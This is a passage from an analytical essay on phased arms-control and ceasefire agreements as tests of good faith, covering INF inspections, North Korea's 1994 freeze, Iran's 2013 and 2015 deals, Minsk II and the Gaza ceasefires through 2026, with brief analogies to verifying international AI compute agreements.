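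The more serious early disputes were about what inspectors could examine. The United States insisted on looking into containers big enough to hold just one stage of a missile, and the two sides disagreed about access to Soviet plants and bases. They settled these questions in May 1988, before the Senate voted on the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told* reported. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, dealt with later problems. Inspectors worked under provisional procedures until the commission agreed on detailed ones in December 1989, according to a chapter of Harahan's history republished by the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments did not let the unfinished rules delay the work, and inspectors had carried out more than 200 inspections by the end of autumn 1988.

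Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, said the inspections had increased confidence about particular sites but were "not an anytime/anywhere regime". A team could confirm that a base held what the Soviet Union had declared, but could not search the rest of the country for undeclared missiles. Satellites covered part of that gap. Governments checking declarations of computing power would face a similar gap.

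### Did the early steps reveal Soviet intentions?

An official American account, the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), dates Soviet agreement in principle to intrusive missile inspections to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. The Stockholm rules were not yet in force. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the United States risked a missile treaty because the Soviet Union had kept those rules. By the time of Reykjavik, Western governments could have learned something from the Soviet decision to accept inspectors, but not from how the Soviet Union treated them.

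That decision was informative. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* quoted a Western diplomat at Stockholm who said it could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament talks, and the prediction proved right. But in August 1987 *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, still argued that past Soviet violations made very strict verification essential to any missile treaty. The United States demanded far more verification than it had at Stockholm, and the two countries gained the right to more than 340 inspections in the INF treaty's first full year.

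Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 could explain both agreements. SIPRI credits his policy of openness with breaking the stalemate at Stockholm. Harahan writes that Gorbachev reversed or altered many Soviet positions on the missile treaty. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in a memorandum to separate the missile talks from disputes over strategic weapons and missile defence, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it was ready for a separate treaty. The timing suggests that the decision came from a debate in Moscow rather than from experience with exercise inspections, though it does not prove that the memorandum changed Gorbachev's mind.

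An early step can still be a useful test when it and the later agreement share a cause. A good-faith test relies on the other side's hidden intentions shaping both its early and its later behaviour. If Gorbachev's intentions explain both agreements, then Stockholm was a reasonable predictor of the INF Treaty. But the shared cause weakens the claim that Stockholm brought the treaty about. A government that copied the sequence with a rival like Brezhnev's Soviet Union might get only more notices of the kind agreed at Helsinki.

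The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did see a link between the Stockholm agreement and the missile treaty. He wrote that Europe had crossed a historic threshold when its governments accepted on-site inspection at Stockholm, and that they were now applying the principle to the destruction of missiles. He added that he had heard no complaint that inspections had compromised anyone's security. Stockholm may therefore have helped by making inspection acceptable to officials who had long treated it as spying. If so, it succeeded in building habits, even if Washington learned little from it about Soviet intentions.

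### Were Gorbachev's concessions costly signals?

Kydd applies his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev's concessions, which he discusses as a strategy for winning trust through costly signals. The INF Treaty fits this reading because the Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every American one. Gorbachev also dropped his demand for limits on Reagan's missile defence programme and offered to scrap shorter-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe. Brezhnev's government had rejected a less demanding proposal in 1981, which suggests that a more hostile leadership would not have accepted the 1987 terms.

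Harahan, a historian, explains the revival of the talks differently. He says Gorbachev's selection as leader and the arrival of the American missiles "set the stage for renewed treaty negotiations." His account makes pressure part of the reason the talks resumed. It also weakens the comparison with 1981, when Reagan was offering to cancel missiles that had not yet arrived. By the time the treaty was signed, the United States had 429 of them in Europe. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany, while the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States, so even a Soviet leader with no interest in reassurance had reason to want the trade.

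The treaty is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it appears from the missile totals. Gorbachev's later conduct in Eastern Europe is stronger evidence, because he got much less in return. Darilek writes that Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 eased Western fears, and that Moscow eased them further by letting political change in the region proceed. The Soviet Union had used military exercises to frighten Polish reformers in 1981, but in 1989 it let communist governments fall, a loss that a leader seeking domination would hardly have accepted.

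The INF inspections were also an early step towards the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. American officials had told Congress in 1988 that the INF Treaty was a precursor to it. The order of events fits a good-faith test better here, because three years of inspections and missile destruction came before the signing. But Gorbachev was still in power, so we cannot separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of his leadership in this case either.

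### The treaty's end

The treaty banned the missiles indefinitely but allowed inspections only until 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own intelligence and on the Special Verification Commission, which either government could still convene.

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it repeated the finding each year through 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* identifies the weapon as a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the charge, maintaining that the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres, and a meeting of the commission in 2016 failed to resolve the dispute. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russian officials show the missile to American experts, who could judge its range partly from the size of its fuel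 tanks. The two governments never agreed on an examination that settled the question, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations under the INF Treaty, but its leaders did not share Gorbachev's reasons for accepting them. The inspections of 1988 had tested the Soviet government, which no longer existed, and the right to inspect had lapsed 13 years before the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty.

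## Nuclear freezes as first steps: North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2013

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles at declared bases but could not search the rest of the country. The same limitation helped ruin a 1994 agreement with North Korea. North Korea kept a monitored freeze on its plutonium plants for eight years, but secretly worked on enriching uranium during that time. Iran agreed to a freeze in 2013 and kept it, then complied with a much larger agreement until after the United States withdrew.

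A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it out. Reactors are large and give off heat, so satellites can usually find them. Most countries that enrich uranium use centrifuges, which fit inside an ordinary-looking building. A state that freezes its reactors may therefore still have a second route to a bomb that is much easier to hide.

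### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and declared its nuclear material in 1992 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single round of reprocessing. The inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the fuel from its working reactor at Yongbyon, destroying evidence of how much plutonium it had made. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter eased the crisis, and the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

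North Korea promised to freeze and later dismantle its plutonium programme. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and would supply fuel oil until the first one was running. A consortium called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) would build the reactors, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money. A later supply agreement matched North Korea's steps to progress on the reactors:

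| Stage of the reactor project | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|
| US letter of assurance, first fuel oil | Freeze five sites and store spent fuel under monitoring |
| Reactor supply agreement | Readmit inspectors to sites outside the freeze |
| Much of the first reactor built, but no nuclear components delivered | Resolve all questions about its past plutonium production |
| Delivery of nuclear components begins | Start sending 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad |
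| First reactor complete | Start dismantling the frozen sites |
| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling them |

The gate in the third row was the most important for judging North Korea's intentions. It came late because the North Koreans regarded the unanswered questions about their past as bargaining leverage and would not give way. American law prohibited the delivery of nuclear components to a country in bad standing with the IAEA, so negotiators scheduled full inspection just before that delivery, which US officials expected in about 1999. The officials told GAO that waiting involved little risk, because if North Korea backed out it would have gained only some oil, some technical help and the "empty shells" of two reactors.

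### What inspectors could see at Yongbyon

Inspectors visited the five sites in late November 1994 and confirmed that the three working plants had shut down and that construction of two larger reactors had stopped. They then stayed in the country, using tamper-evident seals, video cameras and inspections announced 20 minutes to an hour ahead. GAO reported in 1998 that the IAEA was confident operations and construction had stopped at all five sites.

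The inspectors were less sure about other parts of the freeze. North Korea would not let them install instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant. It claimed to have made only about half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for the other, although the US defence secretary had expected both reactors to be finished by 1996. It also insisted on running some reprocessing equipment briefly every month, so that the equipment would still work if the agreement collapsed.

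These refusals were hard to interpret. They could have come from an honest government protecting its leverage or from one hiding plutonium, and the schedule gave North Korea an excuse in either case. It argued that the waste tanks concerned its past production, which it did not have to explain until much later. GAO agreed that the deal let North Korea put off full verification.

Some of the radioactive isotopes that could reveal the reactor's history decay quickly, so each year of delay made the inspection harder and less accurate. The deferral also created a scheduling problem. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency decided in September 2000 that it needed three to four years to check the 1992 declaration. KEDO later scheduled the first nuclear components for mid-2005. To finish by then, the inspectors had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002.

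The Bush administration therefore wanted North Korea to begin the checks well before the agreement required full compliance, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work. The agreement set a deadline for finishing the checks but not for starting them, so the two governments could disagree about whether North Korea was late without either misreading the text.

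### Enrichment outside the freeze

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having admitted this, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge plant.

The freeze covered the reactors and the plants that served them, and the inspectors' seals and cameras could not have detected centrifuges elsewhere. North Korea still broke its word by starting to enrich uranium, because the Agreed Framework committed it to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. Soon after the signing, senior American officials had testified that secret nuclear activity would end US obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) concludes that North Korea largely kept its plutonium commitments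 but "clearly violated understood expectations" by starting to enrich.

Bayes' rule shows that clean reports from Yongbyon could be only weak evidence about this. Suppose again that prior trust is 0.40 and that trustworthy states comply 95% of the time. An exploitative state with a second, hidden route has little need to cheat at the watched site, so suppose it does so only 10% of the time. A clean report would then raise trust from 0.40 to just 0.41. Better cameras would barely change that figure, because the cheating would happen elsewhere. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a state could build undeclared data centres.

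Inspectors can reduce the risk of missing a hidden site by tracking what it would need. A secret enrichment plant, for example, needs uranium, centrifuge parts and skilled staff. North Korea's foreign purchases eventually drew attention, but the Agreed Framework gave inspectors no right to track such supplies.

### Who broke the agreement first?

President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side and North Korea had not. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* argues the opposite. In its account, Washington first got what it most wanted, then fell behind on the reactors and the oil and did little to relax sanctions until June 2000. Republicans who opposed the agreement had won control of Congress within weeks of the signing, and the Clinton administration was reluctant to fight them for funding.

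The reactors were late. The target date for the first was 2003, but workers did not pour its concrete until August 2002. The oil is a less clear case, because North Korea got most of it but could not rely on the timing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation, gives the schedule as 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that (NTI). At a steady rate, about 2.0 million tons would have been due by the end of July 1999. Jones (1999), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testified that 1.9 million had arrived, but that deliveries were irregular for the first three years because KEDO lacked money. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the chairman said KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries.

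North Korea complained openly. In May 1998 it stopped an American clean-up project at Yongbyon and threatened to reopen the frozen sites (Diamond 1998, *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze*).

Who is to blame depends partly on when North Korea began enrichment. American delays cannot explain its decision if it started as soon as it signed, but if it started in 1998, it may have been insuring itself against a partner that seemed unreliable. Kerr's *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery* collects conflicting official estimates. Secretary of State Colin Powell gave the date as 1998 and 1999 in one interview, but three months later told Congress that the programme began "before the ink was dry" on the agreement. The CIA said in November 2002 that the effort to build a centrifuge programme was about two years old. Most of the estimates fall between 1997 and 1999.

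That range suggests the United States fell behind on its commitments first. But the late oil deliveries and slow reactor construction were visible and could be fixed, while North Korea hid its breach and stood to benefit most if nobody noticed. Its secrecy is evidence of bad faith, though a frightened government that expected to be abandoned might also have hidden a back-up programme.

### North Korea was testing the United States

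Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, argues that both accounts wrongly treat the reactors as a reward. If North Korea had only wanted electricity, coal or oil plants would have been quicker and cheaper. Light-water reactors would tie the two countries together for decades, because North Korea would need foreign fuel and expertise and the builders would have billions of dollars at stake. A State Department document from August 1994 recorded that North Korea regarded the reactors "as an indication of US good faith".

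Lawrence describes each pair of steps in the schedule as an exchange of costly signals. KEDO could not recover money it had spent on a foundation, and North Korea could not easily restore a reactor it had left to rust. But Congress would not pay for the reactors, so the Clinton administration passed most of the cost to its allies. This weakened the signal of American commitment and made it easier for the next administration to abandon the agreement. Lawrence finds that changes in North Korea's nuclear behaviour coincided with changes in KEDO's political and financial position. This pattern fits a government that hedged when American commitment looked weak, but it would also fit an exploitative government that prepared to cheat whenever its reward looked doubtful.

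### How the freeze ended

KEDO suspended fuel oil deliveries from December 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced it was lifting the freeze. Between 21 and 24 December its staff cut seals and disabled cameras at the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). They also broke the seals at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained a significant amount of plutonium. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave.

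The United States responded to a breach at an unmonitored site with a step that ended monitoring at the others. This was a poor exchange in the short term. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* notes that the CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating, while the fuel rods were ready for reprocessing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000 but had enough material for four to six by 2008 and about 45 by 2020 (Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*). These figures are highly uncertain, and American intelligence had assessed that North Korea might already have had one or two weapons before the freeze.

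The freeze was effective at delaying North Korea's plutonium production. The two unfinished reactors could have helped produce about 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year, and after eight years of neglect they were in ruins. Lawrence calculates that North Korea had given up more than 98% of its emerging plutonium capacity. Judging the freeze only as a test of intentions overlooks this benefit, though policymakers learned little from the freeze about anything beyond plutonium.

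### "Action for action", 2005–2008

China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas tried again in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 they agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action", with each side taking steps in response to the other's. They soon disagreed about the order of the steps. North Korea wanted light-water reactors before it dismantled its weapons, and called them "a physical guarantee for confidence-building" (Sigal 2007). In October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

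A February 2007 agreement used smaller steps. North Korea would first shut down Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil, then disable the plants and declare all its nuclear programmes in return for aid worth another 950,000 tons. North Korea shut down the site in July 2007 and then began disabling the plants. It delivered its declaration in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day in front of television cameras.

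Blowing up the cooling tower was easy to film but gave up little, because North Korea could rebuild it. The declaration could have been more informative, but it left out enrichment, and the parties had not agreed how to check it. The United States wanted inspectors to take soil and waste samples, which could have revealed past production. American officials said North Korea had privately accepted sampling, North Korea denied it, and talks on a written procedure failed that December. Sigal's *Can Washington and Seoul Try Dealing With Pyongyang For a Change?* describes a suspension of promised South Korean energy aid that continued under President Obama. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second nuclear device a month later.

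The negotiators had given North Korea concessions for a declaration before settling how to verify it. North Korea could therefore complete the step by handing over a document, and its later refusal to allow sampling could be interpreted in the same two ways as its refusals in the 1990s.

### Iran's interim agreement

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to 20%. Weapons usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 20%. Iran had also kept an enrichment plant at Fordow secret until 2009, so its negotiating partners knew from the start that it might have other undeclared sites.

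Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States set out "initial measures" to be followed by a comprehensive solution. In the first step, both sides would take voluntary measures for six months, renewable by mutual consent (Iran Watch 2014).

Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%. It would dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20% and convert the rest to oxide, which is harder to enrich further. It also agreed not to expand its enrichment plants or move closer to operating its unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. Inspectors gained daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They could also visit uranium mines and mills and the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, which gave them some view of the supplies a secret plant would need.

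In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen oil revenue in eight instalments between February and July 2014. Two instalments of $450 million each depended on IAEA confirmation that Iran was diluting its uranium on schedule, and the last of the eight was due on the final day of the six months. If Iran had stopped complying in March, it would have lost most of the money. President Obama could release these funds by waiving sanctions, without asking Congress for an appropriation, so the United States could meet its commitments on time, which it had not managed with the oil it had promised North Korea.

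The IAEA published a report on Iran's compliance every month. On 20 January 2014, the first day of the agreement, it confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching above 5%, and by July Iran had diluted or converted its whole stock of 20% uranium gas. That autumn, inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium into an advanced centrifuge for the first time. American officials raised this with Iran, and Iran stopped. The frequent reports helped because both sides could discuss the same facts within weeks.

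The first phase was still a fairly easy test for Iran to pass. The White House put Iran's foreign holdings at about $100 billion, most of which Iran could not access, and the first phase released only about 4% of the total. Even an Iranian government that planned to cheat later would have had good reason to comply for six months, because much larger gains depended on it.

### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

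The parties extended the interim agreement twice, with further payments of $700 million a month, and concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. It limited enrichment to 3.67% and Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. It also let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, and set out a procedure for gaining access to suspicious undeclared sites within 24 days.

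Iran had to pass the main compliance check before it received the largest reward. It had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and fill the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after the IAEA had verified this work on 16 January 2016.

The IAEA continued to report that Iran was keeping to the limits, except on two occasions in 2016 when its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, slightly exceeded the agreed level. This record is better evidence of good faith than the 2014 reports, because Iran had already received much of its reward. It is still not conclusive because, as critics pointed out, the main limits would expire, so a patient government could obey them all and then lawfully build a large enrichment programme.

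Nobody found out whether Iran would have done so, because on 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. All of this was already true when the United States accepted the agreement, and Iran's record at the monitored sites had not changed.

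Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to keep trade going. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram limit and then the 3.67% limit. It stopped applying the extra inspection rules in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. Iran had held back while the agreement benefited it and expanded its program once the benefit was gone. Either type of state might do that, though people who distrusted Iran saw the expansion as proof of what it had always wanted.

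### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Shortly before the bombing, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 agreement to restore United Nations sanctions.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending their war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). They disagreed almost at once about the order of the steps. The head of the IAEA indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal (AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Iran's spokesman denied that the country had made any new commitments on inspection, according to Iranian state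 media (Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework*, 2026). Iran was now treating inspection, which had been part of the first phase in 2013, as a concession for the last phase.

By 19 November the IAEA had still not gained access to the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. In December its nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran*, 2026).

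Iran may be hiding uranium, but its refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of that than it would have been in 2014. A report on what survived the bombing could help an attacker choose new targets, so even a government with nothing to hide might keep inspectors out.

### What each freeze could detect, and whom it tested

The two freezes differed most in how much they let inspectors see beyond the main plants. In North Korea, inspectors could confirm that five sites were idle, but their monitoring would not detect an enrichment programme elsewhere. In Iran, they could also follow centrifuge production and uranium supplies, so a secret plant would have needed a second, hidden supply chain. Reports of compliance were therefore more informative in Iran, though still incomplete. The IAEA later found uranium traces, apparently from work done mostly before 2004, at several undeclared sites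 that inspectors had missed for more than a decade.

Both agreements also tested the United States' commitment. Oil deliveries to North Korea were late and construction was slow, which correctly suggested that American support for the agreement was weak. Iran received its instalments on schedule and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that American support was strong. The payments were evidence that Obama's administration would keep a promise it could carry out by waiver, but not that Congress or a later president would accept the larger agreement.

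In March 2015, while the interim agreement was still in force and Iran was still receiving money under it, 47 Republican senators published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen." The letter gave Iran better evidence than the payments did about whether a deal would last.

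## Ceasefires in phases: Ukraine in 2015 and Gaza in 2025

In 2026 the United States and Iran disagreed about whether inspections should come at the start or the end of their deal. Similar disputes blocked efforts to end the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Russia and Ukraine never agreed on who had to act first under the Minsk agreement of 2015. In 2025 Israel and Hamas carried out most of the first phase of each of two agreements, but both agreements left the hardest questions for later.

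### What Minsk II required

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine. A ceasefire signed in Minsk that September soon failed. *The Minsk Conundrum* (Allan, 2020) reports that the separatists violated the agreement by holding their own elections five weeks before the date set by Ukrainian law. By February 2015 they and Russian troops were attacking Debaltseve, a transport hub held by Ukraine. The leaders of Germany and France brokered a second agreement, known as Minsk II, on 12 February.

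Minsk II has 13 points, which are annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2202* (2015). These mattered most for the order of steps:

| Point | Obligation | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ceasefire | 15 February 2015 |
| 2 | Both sides pull back heavy weapons | Within 14 days of starting |
| 3 | International monitoring of the ceasefire and pullback | From the first day of the pullback |
| 4 and 12 | Local elections in separatist areas, under Ukrainian law and international standards | Talks start with the pullback; no election date |
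| 9 | Ukraine regains control of its border with Russia | Starts the day after the elections, ends after the political settlement |
| 10 | Foreign forces leave and illegal groups disarm | No date |
| 11 | New constitution and permanent special status for the separatist areas | By the end of 2015 |

Minsk II set many deadlines, but few of its steps depended on earlier ones being completed. For example, Ukraine's parliament had 30 days from the signing to define the area with special status, whether or not the shooting had stopped.

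### Who had to go first?

Ukraine wanted Russian forces to leave and the border to return to its control before it held elections and granted limited self-government. Russia wanted elections and broad autonomy first. Allan, who sides with Ukraine, argues that the two governments were really disagreeing about whether Ukraine would be free to choose its own policies.

Russia had the stronger textual case on the border. Point 9 of the Minsk agreements clearly puts the border handover after the elections and makes it depend on constitutional reform agreed with the separatists, although ECFR's *Ukraine, Russia, and the Minsk agreements* states that the agreements did not specify an order. President Putin also made a practical argument, warning in 2019 that returning the border early could lead to a massacre like the one at Srebrenica in 1995.

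Ukraine relied on points 10 and 12. Point 10 required foreign forces to leave and included no grounds for delay. Point 12 required elections to meet international standards, which the Public International Law & Policy Group's *The Minsk Protocols* (2024) describes as impossible in areas held by Russian-backed forces. Russia could also keep supplying the separatists until it returned control of the border. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the separatists reportedly demanded constitutional neutrality and a say over some Ukrainian laws, neither of which appeared in the agreements.

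Each government could point to something the other had failed to do. In March 2015 Ukraine's parliament decided that special status would take effect only after proper elections and the departure of armed groups. Russia called this decision a breach. A constitutional amendment passed its first vote that August but never got the 300 votes it needed to become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought the amendment would never pass. It also noted that Russia had promised to return the two regions, but that doing so would end its ability to destabilise Ukraine at will.

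Kydd's game helps explain the deadlock, because rivals with very little trust need a small first step. Permanent autonomy and control of the border were both large concessions, and neither government could easily have taken its own back. Even a trustworthy government might have refused to go first.

### The first days of the Minsk ceasefire

The separatists kept attacking Debaltseve after the ceasefire began, arguing that the town lay inside their territory and that the truce did not cover it. They turned back monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) who tried to reach it. The Security Council endorsed Minsk II on 17 February, and Ukrainian forces withdrew from the town the next day.

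This failure was revealing because the separatists and their Russian backers had to choose between keeping the agreement and winning a battle. But Germany and France had no better way to limit the war, so they stood by the agreement despite the attack. In March the European Union tied the length of its economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of Minsk II. This put some pressure on Russia but did not change the order of Ukraine's obligations.

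The OSCE monitors recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 300,000 in 2019. They counted individual explosions and bursts of gunfire, so the totals do not show how many battles took place. The monitors reported what they saw and heard but generally did not assign blame. Most of the restrictions on their access were in separatist areas, and they could not watch the whole border. Their reports showed clearly that the ceasefire was failing but were much less useful for judging who had ordered each violation.

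Russia recognised the two regions as independent on 21 February 2022 and invaded Ukraine three days later. That December, the former German chancellor Angela Merkel said the Minsk process had been an attempt to give Ukraine time. Putin cited this as proof that the other side had never meant to comply, but Merkel's remark does not establish what Ukraine intended in 2015.

### The Gaza agreement of January 2025

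Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. By January 2025 Israel's campaign in Gaza had killed more than 46,000 people, according to the territory's health ministry. A ceasefire took effect on 19 January, with three planned phases of 42 days each:

| Phase | Hamas | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release 33 hostages | Release nearly 2,000 prisoners, leave populated areas and admit more aid |
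| 2 | Release the remaining living hostages | Withdraw fully as the war ends permanently |
| 3 | Return the remaining bodies | Return bodies and allow a reconstruction plan to begin |

Hamas handed over 25 living hostages and eight bodies in the first phase, and Israel released prisoners in return. Both sides held up exchanges. Hamas threatened to stop releases, saying Israel was blocking tents and other aid. Israel delayed the release of about 600 prisoners to protest the ceremonies Hamas staged at hostage handovers. Mediators resolved these disputes, which suggests that both sides wanted the exchange to continue.

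Talks on the second phase were due to start by day 16 but never seriously began. Hamas demanded the permanent end to the war and full Israeli withdrawal that the second phase promised. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government would not leave Hamas armed and in power, and one of his coalition partners threatened to quit if the war did not resume. Israel instead accepted an American proposal to extend the truce in return for more hostages. Hamas refused because it would have given up hostages without assurance that the war would end.

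The first phase expired on 1 March. Israel stopped aid from entering Gaza the next day and resumed large-scale attacks on 18 March, killing more than 400 people that day, according to the health ministry.

The exchanges showed that the two sides would trade hostages for prisoners, but gave little evidence of whether Israel would accept Hamas's survival or whether Hamas would give up power. Both sides had already made their positions on those questions fairly clear in public, so neither needed a test to learn that their aims for the second phase conflicted. The day before the ceasefire began, Netanyahu called it temporary and said Israel reserved the right to return to war.

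### The October 2025 agreement

In September 2025 President Trump announced a 20-point plan for Gaza. Israel and Hamas accepted its first phase in early October, and a ceasefire began on 10 October. Three days later Hamas released all 20 living hostages. Israel released about 250 prisoners serving life or other long sentences and about 1,700 people it had detained in Gaza during the war. Israeli troops pulled back but still held just over half of Gaza.

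Hamas also had to return the bodies of 28 hostages within the same 72 hours. It returned only a few at first, saying that many lay under rubble, while Israel accused it of stalling. Israeli troops recovered the last body in January 2026. Both explanations were plausible, so the missed deadline was weak evidence about Hamas's intentions.

The second phase covers Hamas's disarmament, further Israeli withdrawals, an international stabilisation force and an interim government of technocrats, according to a United Nations summary (2025). The Security Council endorsed the plan in November 2025. The United States announced the start of the second phase in January 2026 and set up the Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee it.

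In May the board told the Security Council that Hamas's refusal to disarm was the "principal obstacle", according to Al Arabiya's *Board of Peace report accuses Hamas of blocking Gaza progress* (2026). Hamas said Israel had failed to meet its own obligations.

### The July 2026 disarmament deal

On 30 July 2026 Trump announced that Hamas and other armed groups had agreed to disarm completely. Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm* (2026) noted that nobody had published the text. The accounts that followed gave different orders of steps:

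- Israeli sources said Hamas had to surrender its weapons, destroy its tunnels and give up power before Israel withdrew, according to Halabi and Eichner (2026), in *Israeli officials*.
- Reuters' *Trump says Board of Peace reached deal for Hamas’ complete disarmament* (2026) described Israeli forces withdrawing as disarmament proceeded.
- An Egyptian source said that the inventory of weapons would begin in connection with the arrival of the technocratic committee and the stabilisation force, according to Xinhua's *What to know about Gaza disarmament pact* (2026).
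- Hamas agreed on condition that Israel end hostilities and withdraw, as Naharnet's *Hamas agrees to disarm if Israel ends hostilities, withdraws from Gaza* (2026) reported.

*Behind Trump's optimism* (Ben Ari, 2026) summed up the problem in Gaza as "no withdrawal without disarmament and no disarmament without withdrawal." In August, Israel rejected parts of the disarmament deal, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israel rejects parts of Gaza disarmament deal*.

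### Where the plan stood in late 2026

Cornwell (2026) reported in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure* that the ceasefire had halted major fighting but the rest of the plan had largely stalled. In November the board blamed both sides. Israel had not let the technocratic committee enter Gaza or made the decisions needed to deploy civilian police. Lee and Amiri (2026) reported in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* that these delays had also held up the stabilisation force.

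On 29 November Israel agreed to admit a first contingent of the force but gave no date. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reported that the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, and that Israel would allow no reconstruction until Hamas disarmed. Netanyahu said Hamas was in "blatant violation" of its commitments and that Israel's strikes protected its security. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, demanded that Hamas disarm without conditions, but also urged Israel to let the committee in.

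Nickolay Mladenov, who leads the board's work on Gaza, told the Security Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments and that Hamas's promise to disarm remained untested, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. If the Egyptian account of the July deal is right, Hamas may not yet have been required to begin the inventory, because Israel had not admitted the committee. On the Israeli account, Hamas was already months late. Hamas's inaction could therefore be a breach or a reasonable wait, depending on an unpublished text.

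Good faith is easier to judge from conduct that no dispute over the order of steps could excuse. In August the board reported that Hamas was rebuilding tunnels, according to i24NEWS's *Board of Peace* (2026). A group preparing to disarm would have little reason to do that, although a group expecting another attack might. Mladenov also urged Israel to stop strikes that did not address an immediate threat. Israel's security concerns do not easily explain such strikes.

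### Bargaining power spent early

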